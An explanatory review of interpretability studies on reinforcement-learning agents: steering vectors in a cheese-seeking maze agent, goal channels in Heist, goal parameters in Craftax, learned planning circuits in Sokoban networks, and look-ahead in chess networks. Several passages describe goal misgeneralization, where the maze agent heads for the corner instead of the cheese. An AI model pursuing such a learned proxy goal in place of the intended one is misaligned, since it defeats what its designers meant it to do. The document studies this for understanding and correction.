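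Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. The team proposes that the vector represents cheese at a particular place, so subtracting it hides the cheese, while adding it only indicates cheese where the network has already detected some. If the vector represented a general drive towards cheese, adding it should have made the mouse fetch cheese more often. The team's explanation is also supported by the fact that the vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave exactly as it did with no cheese in the image. In a few mazes the behavior differed, so the explanation is only approximately right.

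To compute the top-right vector, the researchers altered a maze so that a path reached the extreme top-right square, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. To the team's surprise, subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Combining the two vectors made the mouse ignore the cheese and go further into the corner. Each vector works in only one direction, so neither can both strengthen and weaken a goal.

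The cheese vector also influenced work on language models. After seeing it work in only a few mazes, Turner estimated a 60% chance that the same technique would be important for language models. Turner's team and others have since steered language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, by adding vectors to their activations.

### A belief or a motive?

The team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of the forum post objected that the channel more likely encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief. An agent with a false belief will go to the wrong place even though its goal hasn't changed, just as a shopper who is falsely told that the bakery has moved will look for bread on the wrong street.

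One author replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to a place, which is the cheese's location if there is cheese. By this definition, changing channel 55 changes part of the motivation. The author added that any motivation must consist of operations that don't individually look like motivation, so it is unsurprising that a single channel seems only to record a location. Another author pointed out that the channels are not interchangeable. Edits to channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, which suggests that each channel feeds a computation that favors cheese under slightly different conditions.

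The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simpler operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control more capable agents. The reader thought such an agent might respond to a false belief with a complicated plan that nobody could foresee. The author agreed that such redirection was unlikely to be practical for very advanced AI, and said the work was mainly meant to show how learned motivations are built.

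The evidence mostly supports the reader's description of channel 55. Subtracting the cheese vector has nearly the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it doesn't make the mouse pursue cheese more strongly. The channels supply a location to later circuits, which determine how much it influences the mouse relative to the corner. The team said it did not yet understand how the later layers use the channels. It had found an input to the goal, but not the part of the network that weighs the cheese against the corner.

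### From location to direction

A later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), started instead at the last convolutional layer. Its author made pairs of mazes that differed in one wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels whose activations changed a lot between them. The sum of the activations in channel 121 was high when the path led up, and the sum in channel 73 was high when it led right. Other channels corresponded to left, down or a mixture of directions.

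These channels are reliable only in mazes like those in training. One test used mazes in which the mouse stood at the decision square and the sum for channel 73 was above 30. When the cheese was in its training region, the way to it led right in nearly every such maze, and the mouse went right in 98%. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98%, but this led to the cheese in only 33% and to the corner in 65%. The final layers respond to the channel in the same way in both settings, but when the cheese is outside its training region, the channel often points to the corner, and more often the further the cheese is from there.

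To check that such a channel influences the mouse's actions, the author placed cheese at the bottom right of 1,000 mazes, where going up is usually a mistake, and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before. This is sound causal evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but zeroing the channel isn't a general repair, because the test used only mazes of this kind. The information is also spread across many channels. When the author zeroed the 16 most important channels together in one maze, many action probabilities changed, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

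The study therefore places the mixing of goals before the final decision. By the last convolutional layer, a single channel already combines "the cheese is up" with "the corner is up". The study does not establish why training produced such channels. The author's self-described wild guess is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn to go to the cheese, and stopped changing once it reached the cheese every time, with the older habit still in place. Testing this would require checkpoints from the training run, but the study examined only the finished network.

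### Would a stronger algorithm have learned to fetch the cheese?

In the online discussion of the team's results, one commenter suggested that the mixture of goals was a sign of a weak learning algorithm. The commenter proposed DreamerV3 as a stronger one. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains an actor and a critic on that model's predictions. The commenter expected it to learn faster on the same mazes and to fetch the cheese far more often in new places, with even odds that it would do so more than 90% of the time. If so, shard theory would describe a temporary limitation, and better algorithms would produce agents that look more like pure maximizers of reward.

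One of the researchers replied that the network reached the cheese in almost every training episode, so it wasn't weak at its task. A network with a quarter as many channels per layer did the same. Networks that the team trained from scratch behaved similarly. Even the agent trained with cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region sometimes went to the corner instead. The researcher would have been somewhat surprised if DreamerV3 got the cheese more than 90% of the time, and very surprised if it did so more than 99% of the time.

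The reply answers the objection that the network was too small or had trained too little. The training mazes contain no cheese outside the top-right region, so a more capable agent gets no more information than a weak one about what to do when the cheese is elsewhere. But the reply doesn't settle what a different algorithm would learn, because algorithms can differ in how they generalize from the same data. An algorithm that must predict when reward arrives might learn that touching cheese causes it, and that rule would hold anywhere in the maze. The two sides exchanged odds but didn't present experimental results.

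### Several targets in one maze

The maze contains only one kind of object for the mouse to find, so a channel that tracks cheese would look the same as one that tracks any object worth reaching. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examined an agent in Heist, a related game with several targets. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks in front of a gem. The network had five convolutional layers and solved nearly every level after training with PPO for about 800 million steps.

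The agent learned to prefer the order in which it had collected keys during training, when locks made that order necessary. In a maze with four arms, no locks and a different object in each arm, it took the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. The result resembles that of Langosco and colleagues, whose agent kept gathering keys it didn't need, and shard theory's proponents would expect this kind of behavior.

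After its first layer, the network used the same channels for different targets. The researcher ran the agent along a corridor and, at each step, swapped the object at the far end. The channels' average activation followed almost the same curve for each object (with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 in two later layers), but at a different level. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time, did not separate the objects either. The first layer did have individual channels that detected blue keys, red keys or gems with more than 90% accuracy, so the network starts with specialized detectors and merges their signals later.

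If the level of activation encodes the target, adding a constant to a whole layer might change the target. In a late convolutional layer, adding 4.8 to every activation made the agent go to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around. Steering vectors like those from the cheese maze gave much less precise control. The researcher had to find the right constants by trial and error. In an earlier layer, a positive shift of only 0.3 led to the red key, so the direction of the shift does not reliably predict the target.

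The proposed mechanism is spatial gating. In a typical channel, activations are strongly negative over the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero around each object once the agent collects it. One channel's average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive constant to the layer's activations would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. This accounts for the switch to the green key, though the researcher could not explain why a negative shift leads to the red one.

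The best evidence for gating comes from setting the activations over three arms of the maze to zero. The agent then went into the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. It avoided the edited arms whichever object they contained, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. The network produces zeros in normal play, so this test avoids the main weakness of the +5.5 edit in the cheese maze. The result supports the idea that negative values mark places as worth visiting. It is harder to reconcile with the summary's other description of negative values, as suppressing future targets, because removing the suppression should have attracted the agent.

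The thesis contrasts this arrangement with the earlier network's dedicated cheese channels and suggests that agents with several goals represent them differently from agents with one. The comparison can't establish this because the Heist network also had a third as many convolutional layers and trained on unlimited levels, and either difference could have contributed to the contrast. Most of the results also come from one checkpoint of one training run. The gating pattern appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed.

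### Goals in a more open-ended game

*Craftax*, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, has no fixed end point, unlike Heist and the cheese maze. The agent earns rewards for a long list of achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, it has to gather wood to make a table, which it needs to make a pickaxe. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* describes an attempt to find and change the goals of an agent in this game. The agent was a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 5 million parameters. Its input was a record of past observations, and it had trained with PPO for a billion steps.

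The researcher first trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict what the agent would do next, including its next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. These probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observations did equally well, because the agent's surroundings and possessions usually make the next sensible action obvious. The results were therefore not evidence of a stored goal beyond what could be inferred from the screen. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors also did not make the agent pursue other goals. The agent may still represent goals in a form that linear probes miss.

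The researcher then turned from activations to weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and penalized changes to the parameters so that few would change much. They copied only the most-changed parameters into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 parameters, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fully retrained one. This worked for hunting various creatures, gathering materials, making torches and arrows, and placing stone on water or lava.

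Which parameters changed depended partly on the task. Retraining on the same reward with five different sets of game levels changed many of the same parameters, far more than expected by chance. The parameters changed by training to hunt zombies also overlapped heavily with those changed by training to hunt skeletons, which takes similar skills. When the researcher copied in the parameters for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

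The researcher considered the evidence about goals inconclusive. The parameters might evaluate actions against a goal, or they might only strengthen reflexes the agent already had, such as mining coal when coal is in view. The researcher found no sign of long-range planning that could be redirected to a new goal, and so leaned towards reflexes, comparing them to shards. The changes were also sparse partly because the penalty favored small changes. All the retrained copies started from the same agent, so their overlap doesn't show that a separately trained agent would keep its cow-hunting parameters in a similar place.

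Both the cheese channels and the *Craftax* parameters let researchers redirect an agent. Turner's team found the cheese channels by inspecting a trained network, whereas the *Craftax* researcher first had to train an agent with a reward for hunting cows to find the parameters for that goal. Researchers therefore cannot use the *Craftax* method to discover which goals an unfamiliar agent already has.

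## Sokoban: a planning algorithm learned without a model

The *Craftax* researcher found no sign of long-range planning in that agent, but agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, form plans dozens of moves long. Researchers have traced much of the computation to individual weights. These agents trained without a model of the game. They had no simulator to try moves in, and they were not trained to predict the next position.

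### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, if that square is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so many mistakes are permanent. For example, a box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out, and the level is lost if that corner isn't a target. Other pushes earn reward immediately but make the level unsolvable, and the harm shows only many moves later. If there is a target at the mouth of a corridor and another box inside, for instance, filling that target first shuts the player out of the corridor.

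*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that later studies examined. It has three convolutional layers with memory, each of which keeps a hidden state of 32 channels laid out like the board. For every move, the network runs the three layers in order three times, using the same weights each time. Each pass through all three layers is called a tick. The hidden state carries over from move to move, so the network can continue a computation it began on an earlier move.

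Guez and colleagues trained the network with an actor-critic algorithm on 900,000 generated levels, each with four boxes. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and -1 for pushing a box off a target, with a small penalty for every step. After a billion steps it solved 99% of new levels. An agent that learned an explicit model of the game and simulated moves with it solved 84%, and a recurrent network without the grid layout solved 74%.

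The researchers then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps before their first move. With these thinking steps, DRC agents solved about 5% more levels from a harder set. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior and counted this benefit as one of its signs. Behavior alone can't show whether the network computes a plan or uses heuristics that happen to improve with time.

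### Reading the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition of planning, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. The researchers trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels.

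A push affects only neighboring squares, so they expected a planning network to store its plan square by square. They trained linear probes for two properties of each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and if so from which side;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square again, and if so in which direction.

Each basic probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored at that square. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation. They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a class and most of its guesses are right. For the four push directions, the basic probes scored 0.80 to 0.93 across the layers, while the baseline scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When probes could read a 3 × 3 patch of squares, the baseline rose to about 0.4, and probes on the network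 scored 0.92 to 0.94. For the agent's own steps, the basic probes scored 0.72 to 0.84.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of its next moves. Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only modestly better than their baseline, even though they had access to an entire layer. The plan is therefore closer to a set of directions marked on the board than to a list of moves.

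While the agent stood still for five thinking steps, the network ran 15 ticks on an unchanged board, and the decoded plan became a better prediction of what the agent later did. Since the game provided no new information, the improvement came from computation inside the network.

Pictures of the decoded plans suggest how this happens. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would have blocked the corridor. Within a few ticks, a longer, workable route had replaced that one. The researchers took this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. But they chose such examples from levels they had designed by hand, so the pictures don't show how often the network replaces a bad plan.

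### Writing in a different plan

Bush and colleagues edited the map to test whether the agent uses it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short option. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

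| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in some cases, and their success varied widely between sets (the standard deviation for the agent's path was above 30 points in every layer). Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short path can keep the agent from taking it. The clearest result is for the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

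Another experiment used edits to help the agent. In 200 levels with the kind of corridor described earlier, the agent always failed without thinking steps but solved the vast majority with enough of them. Writing part of the correct plan into the hidden state also let it solve levels it otherwise failed, without extra time, because the edit replaced computation that would have taken the network more ticks.

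All of these levels were handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC agent and ran a similar test on ordinary difficult levels. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the hidden state along the probe's directions changed a box's movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent seemed to resist edits that would have trapped a box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted cases where any of the three alternative directions worked. The equivalent figure for the agent's own steps was 20.7%.

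This low figure seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' success in redirecting the agent's path. The difference is probably due to the levels used. Bush and colleagues edited the path while the agent was walking freely. In ordinary play, the agent spends many moves pushing boxes, and during those moves the plan for the box determines the agent's steps.

### Fifty checkpoints

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes to decode the agent's plans and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. This number rose as the probes decoded the plans better. The thinking steps helped little when the plans were poorly formed, and helped reliably only once the probes could decode the plans well.

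This is a correlation within one training run, and most things about an agent improve early in training. The researchers also made a more specific comparison, measuring how much the decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking time. Checkpoints whose plans improved more also solved more additional levels. This links the benefit to refining the plan, though the researchers didn't intervene on training to confirm it.

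The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 acquired most of its benefit from thinking steps within the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps. After about 200 million training steps, the benefit stopped growing on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers speculated that the agent was learning when to take time to think without being forced to.

### Path channels

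Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the 1.29-million-parameter network from the 2024 study. They found they could read the plan without probes because individual channels represent it. In a box-right channel, for example, strong activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

The researchers classed 59 of the 96 hidden channels as path channels. Twenty of these represent box movements, ten represent the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark objects, eight represent the next action, and 21 could not be interpreted by the researchers.

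Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first, and then the second push transfers to a short-term channel.

To test the classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current image. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. This is good evidence that the path channels carry most of the plan from move to move. The 10.5% loss shows that the other channels also store something useful.

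They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action. The table compares the success rates of these edits with the best-case figures for the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
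| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The next-action channels have the highest scores, but these are the weakest evidence of planning because the channels lie directly before the output. The more important score is for the box-movement channels, and it is only slightly higher than the earlier probe's score, with overlapping margins of error. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the probes had found a predictive representation and not a causal one. That conclusion is too strong for the box probe, though it fits the agent probe better.

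### One box's path

The researchers illustrated the algorithm with a box that has two equally short routes to its target, down then right or right then down. The network chooses between them as follows.

1. Filters that read the image activate path channels near the objects. They mark squares leading away from the box and squares leading into the target. Fragments of both routes are present within the first few ticks.
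2. Small filters called plan extension kernels copy each activation to the next square along its direction. Forward kernels extend the route from the box, and backward kernels extend it from the target. Weaker kernels start turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, so the network tends to continue straight when it can.
3. Negative contributions at the target and next to the box cancel any further extension, so the route does not run past its ends. Walls have the same effect.
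4. At the box's square, the down and right channels are now both active. Each short-term channel strengthens itself and suppresses the others, an arrangement known as winner-takes-all. The down channel strengthens itself slightly more, which breaks the tie by the end of the second move.
5. The extension kernels spread this outcome along the routes. Down-then-right becomes stable and the alternative fades.
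6. Other kernels copy the box's route into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. The next-action channels pick out the movement at the agent's current square and pass it to the output.

When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This confirms that the network uses those connections to make the choice in step 4.

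The extension kernels can also undo a bad route. In a 20 × 20 level, the route growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the kernels for straight lines are stronger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The second wall produced a strong negative activation, which the kernels carried back along the route, square by square, until it weakened the first choice at the junction. The other branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box.

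To check this explanation, the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative activation. Making the neighboring activation positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The short-term result is harder to interpret because those channels also contain negative activations from winner-takes-all.

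### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues compared the algorithm to parallel bidirectional search, which explores from the start and the goal at once. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They could not find a representation of each plan's value. They also found no relationship between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it.

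The 2025 analysis partly reconciles these views. Routes do compete, and the strength of their activations acts as a kind of score. But the network grows plan fragments that inhibit one another as they develop, rather than building complete plans and then comparing their values.

An experiment on route length shows that this score does not directly favor short routes. The researchers wrote two partial routes into the network's starting state, one 13 squares long when complete and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter. The network usually takes short routes because they connect first, as each kernel extends a plan by only one square at a time.

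Based on these results, Taufeeque and colleagues described the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a term for a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The label is reasonable if pruning and selecting routes counts as optimization, but less convincing if the term requires an explicit objective that the system applies to alternative outcomes. The targets act as fixed starting points for routes, and no one has found a separate, replaceable part of the network that represents "boxes on targets" as a goal.

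### Other seeds and larger boards

The researchers looked for the same structures in four more networks trained from different seeds. An automatic method labeled channels by how well they predicted future moves. Across all five networks, including the original, it found an average of about 27 box-movement and 7 agent-movement channels per network. All the networks had forward and backward extension kernels. The researchers also report winner-takes-all connections in all four new networks, although in one place they say that only most networks show the typical pattern. The evidence that these structures recur across networks is less thorough than the original analysis, because it relies on channel labels and average weights, without new ablations.

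Checkpoints of the original network show when winner-takes-all formed. For the first 10 million steps, the relevant weights were close to zero. Over the next 9 million, the connections from each direction to itself became positive and those between different directions became negative. The pattern was complete at 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, and then only grew stronger. The researchers did not publish a similar history for the extension kernels.

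The researchers also used their account of the algorithm to fix a failure on large boards. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls. On much larger boards, its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares, apparently because the kernels were only strong enough for the distances in training. The researchers replaced the output layers, which accept only one board size, with simple probes, and multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2. The network could then solve a 40 × 40 version of the level with the misleading junction. In simple zigzag levels, the largest board it could solve grew from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

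The success of this repair supports the explanation that plans fail because their activations decay. It is less specific as evidence about the extension kernels, because the researchers scaled all the weights of this type. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

### What the reward explains

The clearest evidence about reward is the agent's habit of sometimes walking in a small circle early in a level without touching a box. In the 2024 study, each step carried a penalty of 0.1, so a two-step detour lowered the reward by 0.2. Without discounting, the detour increases expected reward if it raises the chance of earning the 10-point bonus by more than 2 percentage points. Discounting raises this threshold, but the detour can still be worthwhile when one wrong push would make the level unsolvable.

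Taufeeque and colleagues found several signs that the agent was gaining time to plan. Its plans were worse than usual when it started circling, and they improved about 60% faster per step while it circled. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers made it stand still instead of circling, it then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

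The researchers then changed the reward. The original agent could not stand still, so they trained new agents that could, and gave standing still a smaller penalty than walking, by varying amounts. They expected the agents to gain time by standing still instead of circling, and the total number of steps spent on the two to hardly change. The results were largely as predicted. Agents stood still more when the penalty for it was smaller, while the combined number of waiting and circling steps stayed roughly constant. This is a rare case in which researchers changed a reward, predicted how behavior would change, and found that change in newly trained networks. However, they predicted how an agent would get time to think, which is much narrower than predicting its goal.

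The reward must also be why routes lead to targets, since nothing else in training distinguishes a target from any other colored square. But none of these studies changed the reward for placing boxes and then examined the resulting circuits. The size of the step cost may matter little. Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues list it as 0.01, a tenth of the value in the 2024 study, yet the agents in the Bush and 2024 studies developed similar plans. Those agents also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

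The route-length experiment shows a small gap between the reward and what the network learned. The reward penalizes every step, but the network selects whichever route connects first. On ordinary boards, the first route to connect is nearly always the shortest, so training did little to separate the two criteria. The gap is harmless here, and it appeared only when researchers wrote unfinished routes into the hidden state.

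### What the architecture and the puzzle explain

Much of the algorithm's form follows from the network's design. The network's channels have the same layout as the board, so a map is a natural way to store a plan. Its filters reach only one square in each direction, so a plan has to grow step by step. Because the network runs the same layers repeatedly, the same filters can extend a route many times.

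The repeated ticks are not essential, however. Bush and colleagues found similar plan representations in a nine-layer DRC with one tick per move, and in an ordinary convolutional network without memory, which appeared to refine its plan from layer to layer. They also reported preliminary evidence that a DRC trained on a version of Pac-Man plans. All of these networks were convolutional, and all the games were played on grids. A network without a grid layout might solve Sokoban quite differently.

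The puzzle's structure explains other features of the algorithm. Each push has a fixed, local effect, so one small kernel can represent it everywhere on the board. This gives the network part of a world model, although nothing in its training required one. The same simple geometry lets the network trace a route backward from a target as easily as forward from a box. Because wrong pushes are permanent, an agent that completes its plan before acting gets more reward. Bush and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to choose which properties to probe for. It led them to the right kind of representation, but it did not reveal the winner-takes-all mechanism or the way negative values prune a route.

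Several parts of the agent's behavior remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another, and returns to the first. This saves walking, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how the agent decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle can also change which plan it follows, even when the best solution stays the same.

It is also unclear how much the algorithm depends on the variety of training levels. Guez and colleagues trained DRC agents on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels. The agents trained on only 1,000 solved fewer levels, even among those they had trained on, perhaps because they had too few easy ones to learn from first. With 10,000 training levels, the three-layer network's solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. For a smaller network with one layer and one tick, the gap was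 33.5 points. These results suggest that both the data and the architecture affect whether an agent learns a general method. No one has reported whether the agents trained on fewer levels also contain path channels and extension kernels.

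## Chess: concepts, look-ahead and the habits that override it

The Sokoban agents learned directly from reward and had no simulator to try moves in. The strongest chess networks instead learn to imitate the results of a search program, which tries out moves in each position during training. Researchers have found that one such network looks ahead internally. They have also found thousands of positions where its middle layers favor the winning move but its final output is a different move.

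### Learning from search

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its network takes in a board position and has two outputs on top of shared layers. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head estimates how the game will end. The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest score:

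$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $P_a$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $n$ is the total for all moves from the same position, and $Q_a$ is the average value of the positions the move has led to. The factor $c$ controls how much the search explores. The search tries a move if the policy head favors it or if it has led to good positions so far. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates $Q_a$ for every move on the path to it.

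The share of visits that each move receives, written π, is the training target for the policy head. If p stands for the policy head's own probabilities, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + \text{value and regularization terms}$$

The value term trains the value head to predict the result of the game. Gradient descent on the policy term changes each move's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to π(a) − p(a), where π(a) is the move's share of search visits and p(a) is the probability the policy head gives it. If the policy head gives a move 5% and the search spends 90% of its visits there, the difference is 0.85, and the network learns to play the move more often, even if the player who made it went on to lose.

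Reward therefore reaches the policy indirectly. Game results train the value head, whose estimates guide the search, and the policy head learns to copy the search. Researchers have trained networks for Go and Hex in the same way.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether a network that had never seen a human game would represent concepts human players use. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, an engine with hand-written rules for scoring material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a position contains a fork or a pin.

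The network had 20 blocks of layers with 16,384 activations each, and it trained for a million steps. For every concept, the researchers fitted linear probes to each block at many checkpoints, with a penalty that made each probe rely on few activations. The test positions came from human games, so they stayed the same while AlphaZero's own play changed. As controls, the researchers fitted probes to the raw input and to random numbers.

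Probes began to detect many concepts around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training. The network's choice of opening moves changed rapidly in the same period. At first, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score, which combines all its rules. From 64,000 steps on, probes on the tenth block predicted it with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

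The probes also suggested that the network looks ahead. They detected whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move with increasing accuracy from block to block, so the network was working out at least one move of consequences by itself. By contrast, probes for threats and for the balance of material were most accurate in early blocks and much less accurate in later ones. Later blocks may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe misses.

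McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from chess concepts to see which ones mattered. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. The probes can't explain this order. Piece counts are easy to compute and usually indicate who is winning, so a network might well use them first under many training methods.

In a second training run, concepts appeared at similar times and depths. These results give a more complete history of a network's development than exists for the maze or Sokoban agents, but they cover only two runs. They are also correlational, because McGrath and colleagues did not edit the network to test whether its moves depended on the information the probes detected. The method also finds only concepts that someone thought to look for. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted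 new concepts from AlphaZero without human labels and had four leading grandmasters study them.

### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's approach. One of its networks is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. It processes each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model processes each token, and attention heads move information between squares. Researchers can therefore examine what the network stores on a particular square.

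*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined this network without its search. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line. They discarded puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

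The researchers used activation patching to test whether the choice of first move depends on the follow-up. They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept the changes that greatly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered position into the original.

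In layer 10, doing this to the square where the follow-up move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of only 0.55.

One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination. This connection is one of about 1.5 million in the network. When the researchers set it to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

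Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the follow-up move. Their connections resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the follow-up was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the move's destination square, so that the network could not compute what a rook there would attack. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

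Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the follow-up move would land, given the first move's destination. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

These results are strong evidence that the network uses information about its own future moves. Three methods agree, and the edits target specific squares and connections. Jenner and colleagues list several limits. They did not describe the full algorithm, and they tested one line of play at a time, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. They chose unusually complex positions, and chess may favor look-ahead more than other tasks do. Their filtering also left a set with many sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the filtered puzzles and 47% of the original ones, and the results were weaker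 in puzzles where it landed elsewhere.

### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the player's third and fourth moves. Probes located the fourth move's destination better than probes on an untrained network, but their accuracy was low. The attention head L12H12 seemed to respond to patterns of squares wherever they occurred in a line of moves, and it could carry information back from the third move as well as the second.

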